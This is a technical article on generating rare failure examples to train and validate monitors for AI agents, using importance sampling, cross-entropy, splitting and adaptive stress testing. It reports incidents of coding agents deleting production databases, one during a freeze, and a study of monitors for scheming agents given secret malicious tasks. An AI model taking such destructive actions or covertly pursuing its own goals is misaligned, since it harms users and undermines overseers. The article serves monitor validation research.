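# Generating failure examples to train and validate monitors for rare AI catastrophes

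## Why monitors for rare failures lack examples

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and read the results. Many companies let agents work without a person checking each step, and some use a monitor to do the checking. A monitor is a classifier or a prompted language model that reads an agent's actions, text or internal activity and scores how likely a failure is. A high score can halt the agent or send the run to a human reviewer. The failures that matter most hardly ever happen, so developers have few real examples for building and testing monitors. Older methods of generating examples come from the validation of aircraft and road vehicles, and newer ones come from work on language models.

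A coding agent destroying its user's data is a good example because it has already happened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how, on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the firm Replit had wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that deleted the files because it mishandled junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk.

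### Terms

A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its inputs, the agent's actions and their results. It is a failure if it meets a stated definition of the harmful event, such as the agent deleting data its user meant to keep. All three incidents qualify, but they belong to different failure modes because they came about in different ways. For example, a destructive call to an outside service is a different failure mode from a cleanup command that follows a misleading folder.

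The trajectories an agent produces in real use make up its natural distribution, and the share of them that are failures is the prevalence. News reports cannot be used to calculate prevalence because journalists cover failures, such as deleted databases, but not uneventful runs, so the reports don't give the total number of runs.

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are failures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, measured the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false alarm rate (the false positive rate), and found a systematic trade-off between the two across most of the 22 models tested. Most monitors give each trajectory a score, and the operator chooses the trade-off by setting the threshold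 above which trajectories are flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the monitor scores a random failure above a random harmless trajectory. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect monitor.

### Training and validation

Developers need examples of failures both to train a monitor and to validate it. In training, they adjust the monitor's weights or prompt until it can tell failures from harmless runs. In validation, they measure its recall on failures that weren't used in training. A training example can be useful without closely resembling any real failure, as long as it teaches the monitor something that carries over to real ones. Validation examples must meet a stricter standard, because if they are easier to spot than real failures, the measured recall will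 be too high, and developers can't detect the error from the measurement alone.

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, had no real cases for training or testing monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Because current models rarely scheme unprompted, the team had language models generate 2,000 trajectories for training. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 others in which agents ran real code and, in the scheming cases, had received a secret malicious task. Half of each set consisted of failures, which are much rarer in real use. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding trajectories and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

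### What rarity does to precision

Suppose the coding agent produces 10 million trajectories in a year and one in a million destroys data, which makes 10 failures. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 9 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless trajectories, so its precision is about 0.09%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 flags would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, and a company might well pay for that to catch nine destroyed databases. It would be less willing if the monitor had a 5% false positive rate, or if each database was gone before anyone looked. For half of the flags to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be slightly below one in a million.

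On a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless runs, the very same monitor has a precision of 99.9%. Neither its recall nor its false positive rate has changed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the general formula. With prevalence π,

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

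They apply the formula to their own monitor, which detects agents that quietly leave a customer-service task unfinished. In their test data, 144 of 165 runs failed, and the monitor had 63% recall and 98% precision at a false positive rate of 10%. By the formula, precision would fall to 25% if only 5% of runs failed and to 6% if only 1% did. Halving the false positive rate to 5% lowers recall to 58% and raises those two precision figures only to 38% and 10%. If one run in a million failed, a 10% false positive rate would produce roughly 158,000 false alarms for each failure caught.

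AUROC, like recall, does not depend on prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to whether one is usable. A monitor that scores 10% of harmless trajectories above every failure and the other 90% below has an AUROC of 0.9. Yet an operator with 10 million harmless runs, reviewing the highest scores first, would have to go through a million of them before reaching the first failure. For rare failures, only the far left end of the ROC curve matters, where the false positive rate is very low. Storf and colleagues therefore concentrate on false positive rates below 20%. That range suits a comparison between prompts, but at 20% an operator with 10 million runs would face 2 million false alarms.

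### How many failures a validation takes

A monitor's false positive rate is easier to measure than its detection rate. Almost every ordinary trajectory is harmless, so a developer can run the monitor over real traffic, count the flags and treat them all as false. If one trajectory in a million is a failure, the resulting error in the false positive rate is at most one in a million. If the monitor flags 10,000 of ten million trajectories, the developer can estimate the rate to within about 2% of its value.

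The same 10 million trajectories contain 10 failures. To measure the monitor's recall, somebody has to find these failures without relying on the monitor, or the ones it missed won't be counted. Even if all 10 are found, a monitor that catches 9 has a measured recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to nearly 100%.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's recall exceeds 95%, the developer needs to test it on 59 independent failures without a miss. If recall were only 95%, the monitor would catch n failures in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4. At one failure per million trajectories, collecting 59 failures takes an average of 59 million trajectories. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 failures, and stricter targets raise it much more.

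| Recall to exceed, at 95% confidence | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss | Ordinary trajectories for the no-miss case, at one failure per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29 million |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 59 million |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299 million |

These are minimum figures, and a good monitor may still fail the test. A monitor with a true recall of 99% catches all 59 failures only about 55% of the time.

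The examples also need to be independent. Fifty-nine deletions that all stem from one faulty script amount to little more than one example, and catching them all shows only that the monitor recognises that script. High overall recall doesn't guarantee high recall on a particular failure mode. A mode that accounts for 2% of failures has about a 30% chance of not appearing among 59 random failures, and a monitor that always misses it could still have 98% recall.

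### When nothing has happened yet

Often no failures have been observed, and the rule of three then gives a limit on the failure rate. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The probability that an event with probability p never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The same rule applies to misses by a monitor. For the 59 failures caught without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/59, or about 5%.

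According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators' guidance now prescribes it for side effects that no patient showed during a drug's trials. The guidance advises against estimating how often a side effect occurs from the reports that doctors and patients send in, for much the same reason that three news stories are weak evidence of how often coding agents delete databases.

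If the coding agent destroys no databases in 10 million trajectories, that rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10 million. The agent could still destroy up to about 300 databases over a billion trajectories.

A record of zero failures is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking any report of "zero events" for how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If the detection would have caught only half of the events, the upper limit on their rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Developers of AI agents therefore need to know the recall of their detection method to estimate an upper limit on how common a failure is, but they need examples of the failure to measure that recall.

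### The precedent of driverless cars

The same arithmetic came up earlier in testing driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, a study from the research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation uses the same formula that gives 59 failures for a monitor, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the reliability, here the chance of getting through one mile without a death.

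That is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had recorded 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Safer cars need more test-driving because information about the rate comes from failures, and safer cars have fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety and called for other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing. In the same year, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) proposed simulating traffic that is riskier than real traffic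 and correcting for the added risk afterwards.

The difficulty remains ten years later. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million of the RAND calculation. By its count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of 58. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. Splitting the data by place causes a similar problem. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. A monitor's recall on a single failure mode is estimated from an even smaller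 sample.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock objects that the RAND approach assumes nothing is known about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would put a car on the road without elaborate precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This seems right, and it applies to monitors too, since 59 million trajectories is the number needed when nothing else is known about the monitor. But much of the earlier confidence in a monitor comes from tests on failures that somebody had to obtain.

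### Where failures can come from

Developers can obtain examples of rare failures in four main ways. In reweighted sampling, or importance sampling, they run the system under altered conditions that make failures more common, then weight each result to correct for the alteration. In directed search, they look for conditions under which the system fails; adaptive stress testing is the best-known form. They can also manufacture failures by having a model write them, or instructing an agent to commit them, as Storf and colleagues did. Finally, they can wait for real failures and search for them in the records of deployed systems.

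Waiting yields failures from the natural distribution, and the table above shows what this requires. Reweighted sampling uses weights to keep a mathematical connection to that distribution. Directed search and manufacture can supply thousands of failures, but usually without such a connection. A monitor's 95% recall on these failures therefore describes its performance only on those that the search happened to reach or that somebody thought to write.

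## Theory: sampling failures more often and reweighting them

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in testing cars, aircraft and robots: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers use importance sampling for the third task, altering the test conditions and weighting the results to correct for the change. Someone building a monitor can also use the weighted failures in place of a random sample of natural ones.

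Suppose the coding agent that destroys data in one run in a million does so only when it can reach a live database. It has this access in one run in a thousand, and it destroys the data in one in a thousand of those runs. If a developer gives the agent access in half of the test runs, one test run in 2,000 ends in a failure, so 59 failures take about 118,000 runs instead of 59 million. Runs with access are 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated prevalence is 59 × 0.002 / 118,000, which is one in a million.

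### The relative error of plain sampling

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, the developer draws N trajectories from the natural distribution and takes the share that fail as an estimate of the prevalence π. Each trajectory counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, which gives a variance of π(1 − π), and the average over N trajectories has a variance of π(1 − π)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by π gives the relative error:

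relative error = √((1 − π) / (πN)) ≈ 1/√(πN).

The error has to be relative because, at a prevalence of one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one in a million. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures at any prevalence, and since the expected number of failures is πN, that requires about 100/π trajectories. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a requirement of 10¹¹ samples for a failure probability of one in a billion.

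A one-dimensional example lets us check every method against a known answer. Let the "trajectory" be a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let any value above 5 be a failure. The probability of failure is about 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating it with 10% relative error takes about 350 million draws from this distribution.

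### The importance sampling estimator

Write p(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the natural distribution and q(τ) for its probability under the proposal distribution. The importance weight is w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ). Let F(τ) be 1 if τ is a failure and 0 otherwise. After N draws from the proposal, the estimate is

π̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(τᵢ) F(τᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true prevalence. The expected value of one term is Σ q(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × F(τ), summed over all possible trajectories. The q(τ) cancels and leaves Σ p(τ) F(τ), which is π.

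The cancellation works only if q(τ) is above zero for every failure that can occur naturally, which is called the support condition. A developer who gave every test agent access to a live database would violate this condition if agents can also destroy data without that access. The estimate would then omit those failures, however many runs the developer made. The proposal can leave out harmless trajectories because they add nothing to the sum.

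The ideal proposal is the natural distribution restricted to failures, q*(τ) = p(τ)F(τ)/π. Every draw from it is a failure with a weight of exactly π, so a single draw would estimate π without error. Nobody can use q* this way, because calculating the weight requires already knowing π, but it is a useful target for the methods below. It is also the distribution a developer would most like to use for testing a monitor, because it contains every kind of failure in its natural proportion.

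In the one-dimensional example, a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 is a good proposal. Half of its draws are failures. The weight is exp(12.5 − 5x), about 4 in a million at x = 5 and about 2.5 in 100 million at x = 6. The squared relative error of a single draw is

e²⁵ × P(Z > 10) / π² − 1 ≈ 5.7,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Averaging over N draws divides this by N, and a relative error of 10% means a squared error of 0.01, so about 570 draws are enough. Plain sampling takes roughly 600,000 times as many.

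A high share of failures does not guarantee this saving. Owen's lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018) notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. A normal proposal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.6 gives infinite variance. Half of its draws are also failures, but far above 5 its probability falls faster than the natural one, so the weights there grow without limit.

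### The cross-entropy method

With a real system the developer rarely knows where to put the proposal. The *Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* presents this as a major drawback of importance sampling and offers the cross-entropy method as an answer. The method requires a family of candidate proposals and a score for how dangerous each trajectory was, such as the smallest gap between two cars. It then works as follows:

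1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the current proposal, starting with the natural distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous fraction of the batch, usually between 1% and 20%. The score of the least dangerous trajectory kept is the threshold. If it is already beyond the real definition of failure, use the real definition.
3. Refit the proposal to the kept trajectories by weighted maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that maximise Σ w(τᵢ) log q_θ(τᵢ).
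4. Repeat with the new proposal, so that the threshold rises, until it reaches the real definition of failure.

The refit approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the ideal proposal and the fitted one. For a normal proposal with a fixed standard deviation, the new mean is the weighted average of the kept draws. The table shows the method's progress on the one-dimensional example, for large batches and a kept fraction of 10%.

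| Round | Mean of the proposal | Share of draws above 5 | Threshold | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00003% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.06% | 3.04 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6% | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 42% | 5 | 5.2 |

A batch of a few thousand draws will almost certainly contain no failures in the first round, but the method still makes progress by moving the mean towards the near misses. Without the weights in the refit, the mean would reach 5.3 after three rounds and keep rising, past the most likely failures towards increasingly extreme ones.

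Once the cross-entropy method has found a proposal, the developer still has to do the importance sampling. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, draw a fresh sample from the proposal and apply the weighted formula to that sample. In the one-dimensional example, the proposal with mean 5.2 needs about 570 draws for a 10% error, the same as the one with mean 5. Because the cross-entropy method only supplies a proposal for importance sampling, the weights can still go wrong in all the same ways.

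The choice of family is one source of trouble. In the example, refitting the standard deviation as well would shrink it to about 0.18. The variance of the estimate would then be infinite, for the reason given above, even though about 85% of draws would be failures.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones, and it needs no proposal distribution or weights. If a run must pass through levels of increasing danger before it fails, the probability of failure is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on. For example, if there are six steps and each has a probability of one in ten, the probability of failure is one in a million.

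In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) start with 250 simulated runs and score how close each came to breaking a traffic rule. They discard the 25 safest. To replace each one, they pick a surviving run at random, copy it up to the moment it first crossed the current danger threshold, and simulate the rest again with new random disturbances. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. Each stage multiplies the estimated failure probability by 225/250, or 0.9, and the last step multiplies it by the share of the final runs that are failures. At 0.9 per stage, reaching one in a million takes about 131 stages.

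Splitting requires a simulator that can resume from the middle of a run, and a score that rises before the failure happens. It would be of little use for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took a single call to a cloud provider, unless something earlier in the run signalled the danger. Innes and Ramamoorthy also report "extinctions", stages at which all runs have the same score and the method has no basis for choosing which to restart. For the rarest of their four traffic rules, discarding too many or too few runs at each stage caused an unacceptable number of extinctions.

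The estimate converges to the true probability as the number of starting runs grows, but it has no general guarantee for a fixed number. Restarted runs also share their openings, so a few hundred final failures may come from a handful of early runs. If they do, they are much less useful as examples than the same number of independent failures.

### Effective sample size

Weighted failures can be worth less than their number suggests as well. If one failure has a weight of 0.9 and nine others share the remaining 0.1, any average over the ten depends almost entirely on the one. The effective sample size measures this loss:

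ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single weight outweighs all the others. In this example it is about 1.2. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) uses a ratio of variances to define effective sample size as the number of direct draws from the target distribution that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the weighted draws do. The formula above only approximates this number. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to work by Kong in 1992 and argue that it rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard even as a reasonable approximation.

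In the one-dimensional example, the effective sample size depends heavily on which draws go into the formula. The 570 draws from the proposal with mean 5 include about 285 failures, whose effective sample size is about 85. Applied to all 570 draws, the formula typically gives a value below 5, because the few draws that land around 2 have weights millions of times larger than those of the failures. Those draws aren't failures, so they don't affect the estimate of π. For the same data, the variance ratio gives 350 million, the number of plain draws that would estimate π equally well. To estimate a property of the failures themselves, such as the share a monitor flags, a developer should calculate the effective sample size from the failures alone.

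A low value is a sign of trouble, but according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a high value does not necessarily mean the method is working.

### Weights over long trajectories

An agent's trajectory consists of many steps, and its weight is a product over all of them. If the proposal changes only how actions are chosen, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, as Corso, Kim and colleagues show, and what remains is

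w(τ) = Π p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ the situation in which the agent takes it. In vehicle tests the "actions" are often disturbances from the environment, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian.

When a weight is the product of many likelihood ratios, its average is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose each step has a standard normal disturbance and the proposal raises its mean by 0.5. The average weight is exactly 1 at any length, but the median weight is 0.88 for one step, 0.08 for 20 steps and about 4 in a million for 100. The average stays at 1 only because of a few enormous weights that a sample of ordinary size won't contain. QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* works through a similar case, in which simulated averages are unreliable estimates of a mean known to be 1.

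Whether this ruins the estimate depends on which disturbances the proposal changes. If the system fails when 100 disturbances add up to more than 50, the weight depends only on their total, so the problem reduces to the one-dimensional example and 570 draws are enough for a 10% error. Adding 20 steps that don't affect the failure, but that the proposal also shifts by 0.5, raises the number of draws needed to about 99,000, and adding 40 raises it to about 15 million. A good proposal therefore changes only the disturbances that contribute to the failure, which is hard to ensure when a neural network learns the proposal from examples. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's 40-step driving scenario, such a network produced more failures from round to round for one traffic rule, but its average estimate of the failure probability was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, while the true value was 0.0036. Text from a language model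 is even longer, with thousands of tokens that each have their own ratio.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a more general rule for how many draws are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event to within a small relative error. The number is around e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal proposal. The rule gives only an order of magnitude, and it assumes that the logarithms of the weights don't vary too widely among failures. In the one-dimensional example, e^D is 1/π, or about 3.5 million, for plain sampling and about 5 for the proposal with mean 5. When steps are independent, their divergences add, so the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of steps on which the proposal differs from the ideal one.

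### Missed failure modes

An estimate can also be badly wrong even when its estimated error is small. Suppose the coding agent has a second failure mode. In another one in a million runs, without database access, it mishandles a folder and deletes its user's files, so the true prevalence of failures is now two in a million. In the developer's tests, half of which still lack database access, this mode occurs about once in two million runs. The chance of seeing it in 118,000 runs is about 6%. The developer will most likely find about 59 failures, all involving databases, and report a prevalence of one in a million with an estimated relative error of 13%.

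The estimator is still unbiased, so its average over many tests is right, but a single test would usually give half the true value and occasionally nine times it. The high estimates occur because a file deletion would have a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a database failure, and a single one would raise the estimate to about 18 in a million.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for the normal distribution. Failures are values above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution with mean γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But with any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper failures alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample stays small.

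If values below −4.5 also count as failures in the one-dimensional example, they make up 92% of all failures. The proposal with mean 5 produces one of them about once in 10²¹ draws, with a weight above 10¹⁵. After 570 draws, the estimate has an apparent relative error of 10% and an effective sample size of 85 among the failures, but it is about 13 times too low. Plain sampling would have done better, since 27 million draws would estimate the failure probability to within 10%.

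This also happens with learned proposals. Corso, Kim and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. A single learned proposal with continuous disturbances tended to find falls to only one side. The estimates were on average 51% too low, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points over ten repetitions, so repeating the whole experiment would not have revealed the error. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran the cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal on a two-dimensional problem with two failure modes. The method found only one of them, and they reported a relative error below 5% in most settings even though the estimates were about 50% too low. Multilevel splitting, which has no weights, also gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same problem.

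Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual diagnostic for such errors, the variance estimated from the weighted sample, is unreliable. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, although some problems need far more draws than others. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, but show with a counterexample that this can fail too, because a weighted sample contains no information about a region it never reached. If the proposal chooses evenly among a million outcomes, one of which has half of the natural probability while the others share the rest equally, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 draws will all miss that one outcome. All the weights are then equal, the largest has a share of 0.1%, and the effective sample size is a perfect 1,000.

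### Mixtures

One remedy is to draw some of the samples from the natural distribution. Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* that this limits the weights. If a fraction α of the proposal is the natural distribution, then q(τ) is at least αp(τ), and no weight can exceed 1/α. With α at 10%, the limit is 10. The mixture also satisfies the support condition and removes the infinite variance of proposals with thin tails.

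Taking a tenth of the draws from the natural distribution does little to find a missing mode. In the example with two kinds of failure, a sample of 570 draws would include about 57 natural ones, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.5 is about 1 in 5,000. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 250 million draws from the mixture, about nine times as many as plain sampling needs, because only the natural draws can reach the larger mode. That is far better than waiting for an event that happens once in 10²¹ draws, but it gives up the advantage of importance sampling. When Corso, Kim and colleagues added the natural distribution to their proposals for the pendulum, the estimates didn't improve. One explanation they offer is that the natural distribution never produced a failure.

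A mixture with one component for each failure mode works much better. With half of the draws from a normal distribution with mean 5 and half from one with mean −4.5, about 940 draws are enough. The weight of each draw should be p(τ) / [(1/M) Σ qₘ(τ)], where M is the number of components. Dividing by the average of the component densities gives a lower variance than dividing by the density of only the component that produced the draw. Corso, Kim and colleagues learned the components together by assigning each sample to the component under which it was most probable and refitting each component only to its own samples. With two components, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right, and the average error shrank from 51% to 4%. But the developer has to choose the number of components, and no component will learn a failure mode that no sample reaches.

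### Efficiency certificates

Arief and his co-authors sought a guarantee against underestimation. They define an estimator as having an efficiency certificate if the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows no faster than some power of log(1/π). If failures become a million times rarer, plain sampling needs a million times as many draws, but this logarithm grows by only about 14. For normal disturbances, a mixture meets the definition if it has a component at every dominating point, which is roughly the most probable failure in its part of the failure region. The example with two kinds of failure has dominating points at 5 and −4.5.

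Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), tries to make sure that no dominating point is missed. It starts with samples from another method, such as the cross-entropy method, and trains a neural network on them to separate failures from harmless cases. It then adjusts the network's threshold so that a case is classed as safe only if an observed safe case was at least as extreme in every respect. Everything else counts as a possible failure. An optimisation program finds all the dominating points of this enlarged region, and importance sampling from the corresponding mixture estimates the region's probability. Since the region contains all real failures, the result is an upper bound on their probability, apart from sampling error. If the initial samples were poor, the bound is too high rather than too low.

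In the two-dimensional problem, the initial samples came from the cross-entropy run that had found only one of the two modes. Deep-PrAE still found both, and its upper and lower bounds enclosed the true probability in every setting, including one where it was about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A simpler version, which used no network and marked everything not proven safe as dangerous, found 64 dominating points when there were only two, and its upper bounds were up to a hundred times looser.

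The guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that any case more extreme than a failure in every respect is also a failure. This is plausible for a car following another that brakes harder and harder, but it is much less clear what "more extreme" would mean for the instructions and files that a coding agent receives. The search for dominating points also assumes normally distributed inputs, although the authors expect it to extend to other distributions without heavy tails. An upper bound on how often failures happen also doesn't supply examples of the failures that the initial samples missed.

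Neither mixtures nor certificates can correct an error in the natural distribution p(τ), which is used to compute every weight. O'Kelly and colleagues estimated theirs from public recordings of highway traffic, and they point out that the probability of an accident is meaningful only to the extent that such an estimate is possible. If the developer believes the coding agent can reach a live database in one run in 1,000, but the true rate is one in 500, every database failure should count twice as much, and no number of further test runs will reveal the error.

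## Theory: searching for the most likely failure

A developer who only needs examples to train a monitor doesn't need a reliable estimate of how often failures happen. Plausible failures may be enough. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulation for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. AST looks for likely failures because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment.

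### How a search works

The tester needs a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings, and a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind. For a coding agent, a disturbance could be a misleading folder or a command that times out. A separate program, the learner, chooses the disturbances. It uses reinforcement learning, which means that it improves by trial and error to earn a higher total reward. The search then works as follows:

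1. The tester resets the simulator to its starting state.
2. At each time step, the learner picks a disturbance x, and the system responds as it normally would.
3. The learner receives log p(x | s) as its reward for that step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance in the current state s.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the learner receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero. If not, it receives a penalty that shrinks the closer the run came to a failure.
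5. The learner adjusts its choices, and the next run begins.

Suppose two sequences of three disturbances can each lead a coding agent to destroy data. In the first, each disturbance is slightly unusual, with a probability of 0.1. In the second, two are routine and the third is a fault at the cloud provider with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Product | Sum of logarithms |
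|---|---|---|---|
| First path to failure | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Second path to failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.000081 | −9.4 |
| Harmless run | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.3 |

The probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the path with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Here the first path is about 12 times as likely as the second. Adding the probabilities instead of their logarithms would have favoured the second path, by 1.8 to 0.3.

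Without a penalty, the harmless run would beat both failures. A penalty of 5 would still leave it ahead, at −5.3, so the penalty has to be larger than the number of points any failure worth finding loses for being unlikely. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car at a crosswalk and set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The likelihood terms in their best runs added up to at most 161, so the learner first gets the car and a pedestrian to collide and only then makes the collision more likely.

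They also replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from its expected value in standard deviations. This changes the ranking of failures. Suppose a system fails once ten standard normal disturbances add up to 5. Ten disturbances of 0.5 are about 77,000 times as likely as a single disturbance of 5 followed by nine zeros. But the substitute reward totals −4.1 for the ten small disturbances and −1.8 for the single large one, so the much less likely failure scores higher. The failures AST finds can therefore be called "most likely" only if the reward follows the probability model.

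### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbance sequences tried so far. Corso, Moss and colleagues divide each round into four steps: selection, expansion, rollout and backpropagation. The algorithm follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new disturbance there, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the total reward to update its estimates along the branch. In the selection step, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

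Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)),

where Q is the estimated reward from choosing x in state s, N counts earlier visits, and c sets how much the algorithm favours options it has rarely tried.

There are infinitely many possible gusts of wind, so without a limit on branches the algorithm would never try the same one twice. It therefore adds a new disturbance at a point in the tree only while the number already tried there is below kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits to that point. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets both k and α to 0.5, so the algorithm tries about 5 disturbances in 100 visits and 50 in 10,000.

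Lee and colleagues received the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read, so they had the learner choose random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random draws. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the run, so the search can return to any earlier point without knowing the program's state. To do the same with a coding agent, a tester would need to reset the agent's files and tools and make the language model's random choices repeatable.

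One seed sets all the disturbances in a time step together, which makes it hard to change one without changing the others. When Koren and colleagues put two pedestrians at the crosswalk, the tree search couldn't keep the irrelevant one walking normally, and it left small sensor errors throughout the run. They also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs a normal distribution for the disturbances. Training shifts this distribution towards disturbances that earned higher rewards. The network found likelier collisions than the tree search in all three scenarios, and it used fewer simulator steps.

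Some systems give no result until the end of a run. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) adapts AST to one such system, software that predicts an aircraft's path. The learner builds a complete route, passes it to the software and gets one reward for the whole route. A tester could test a coding agent the same way by writing the entire task before the agent starts.

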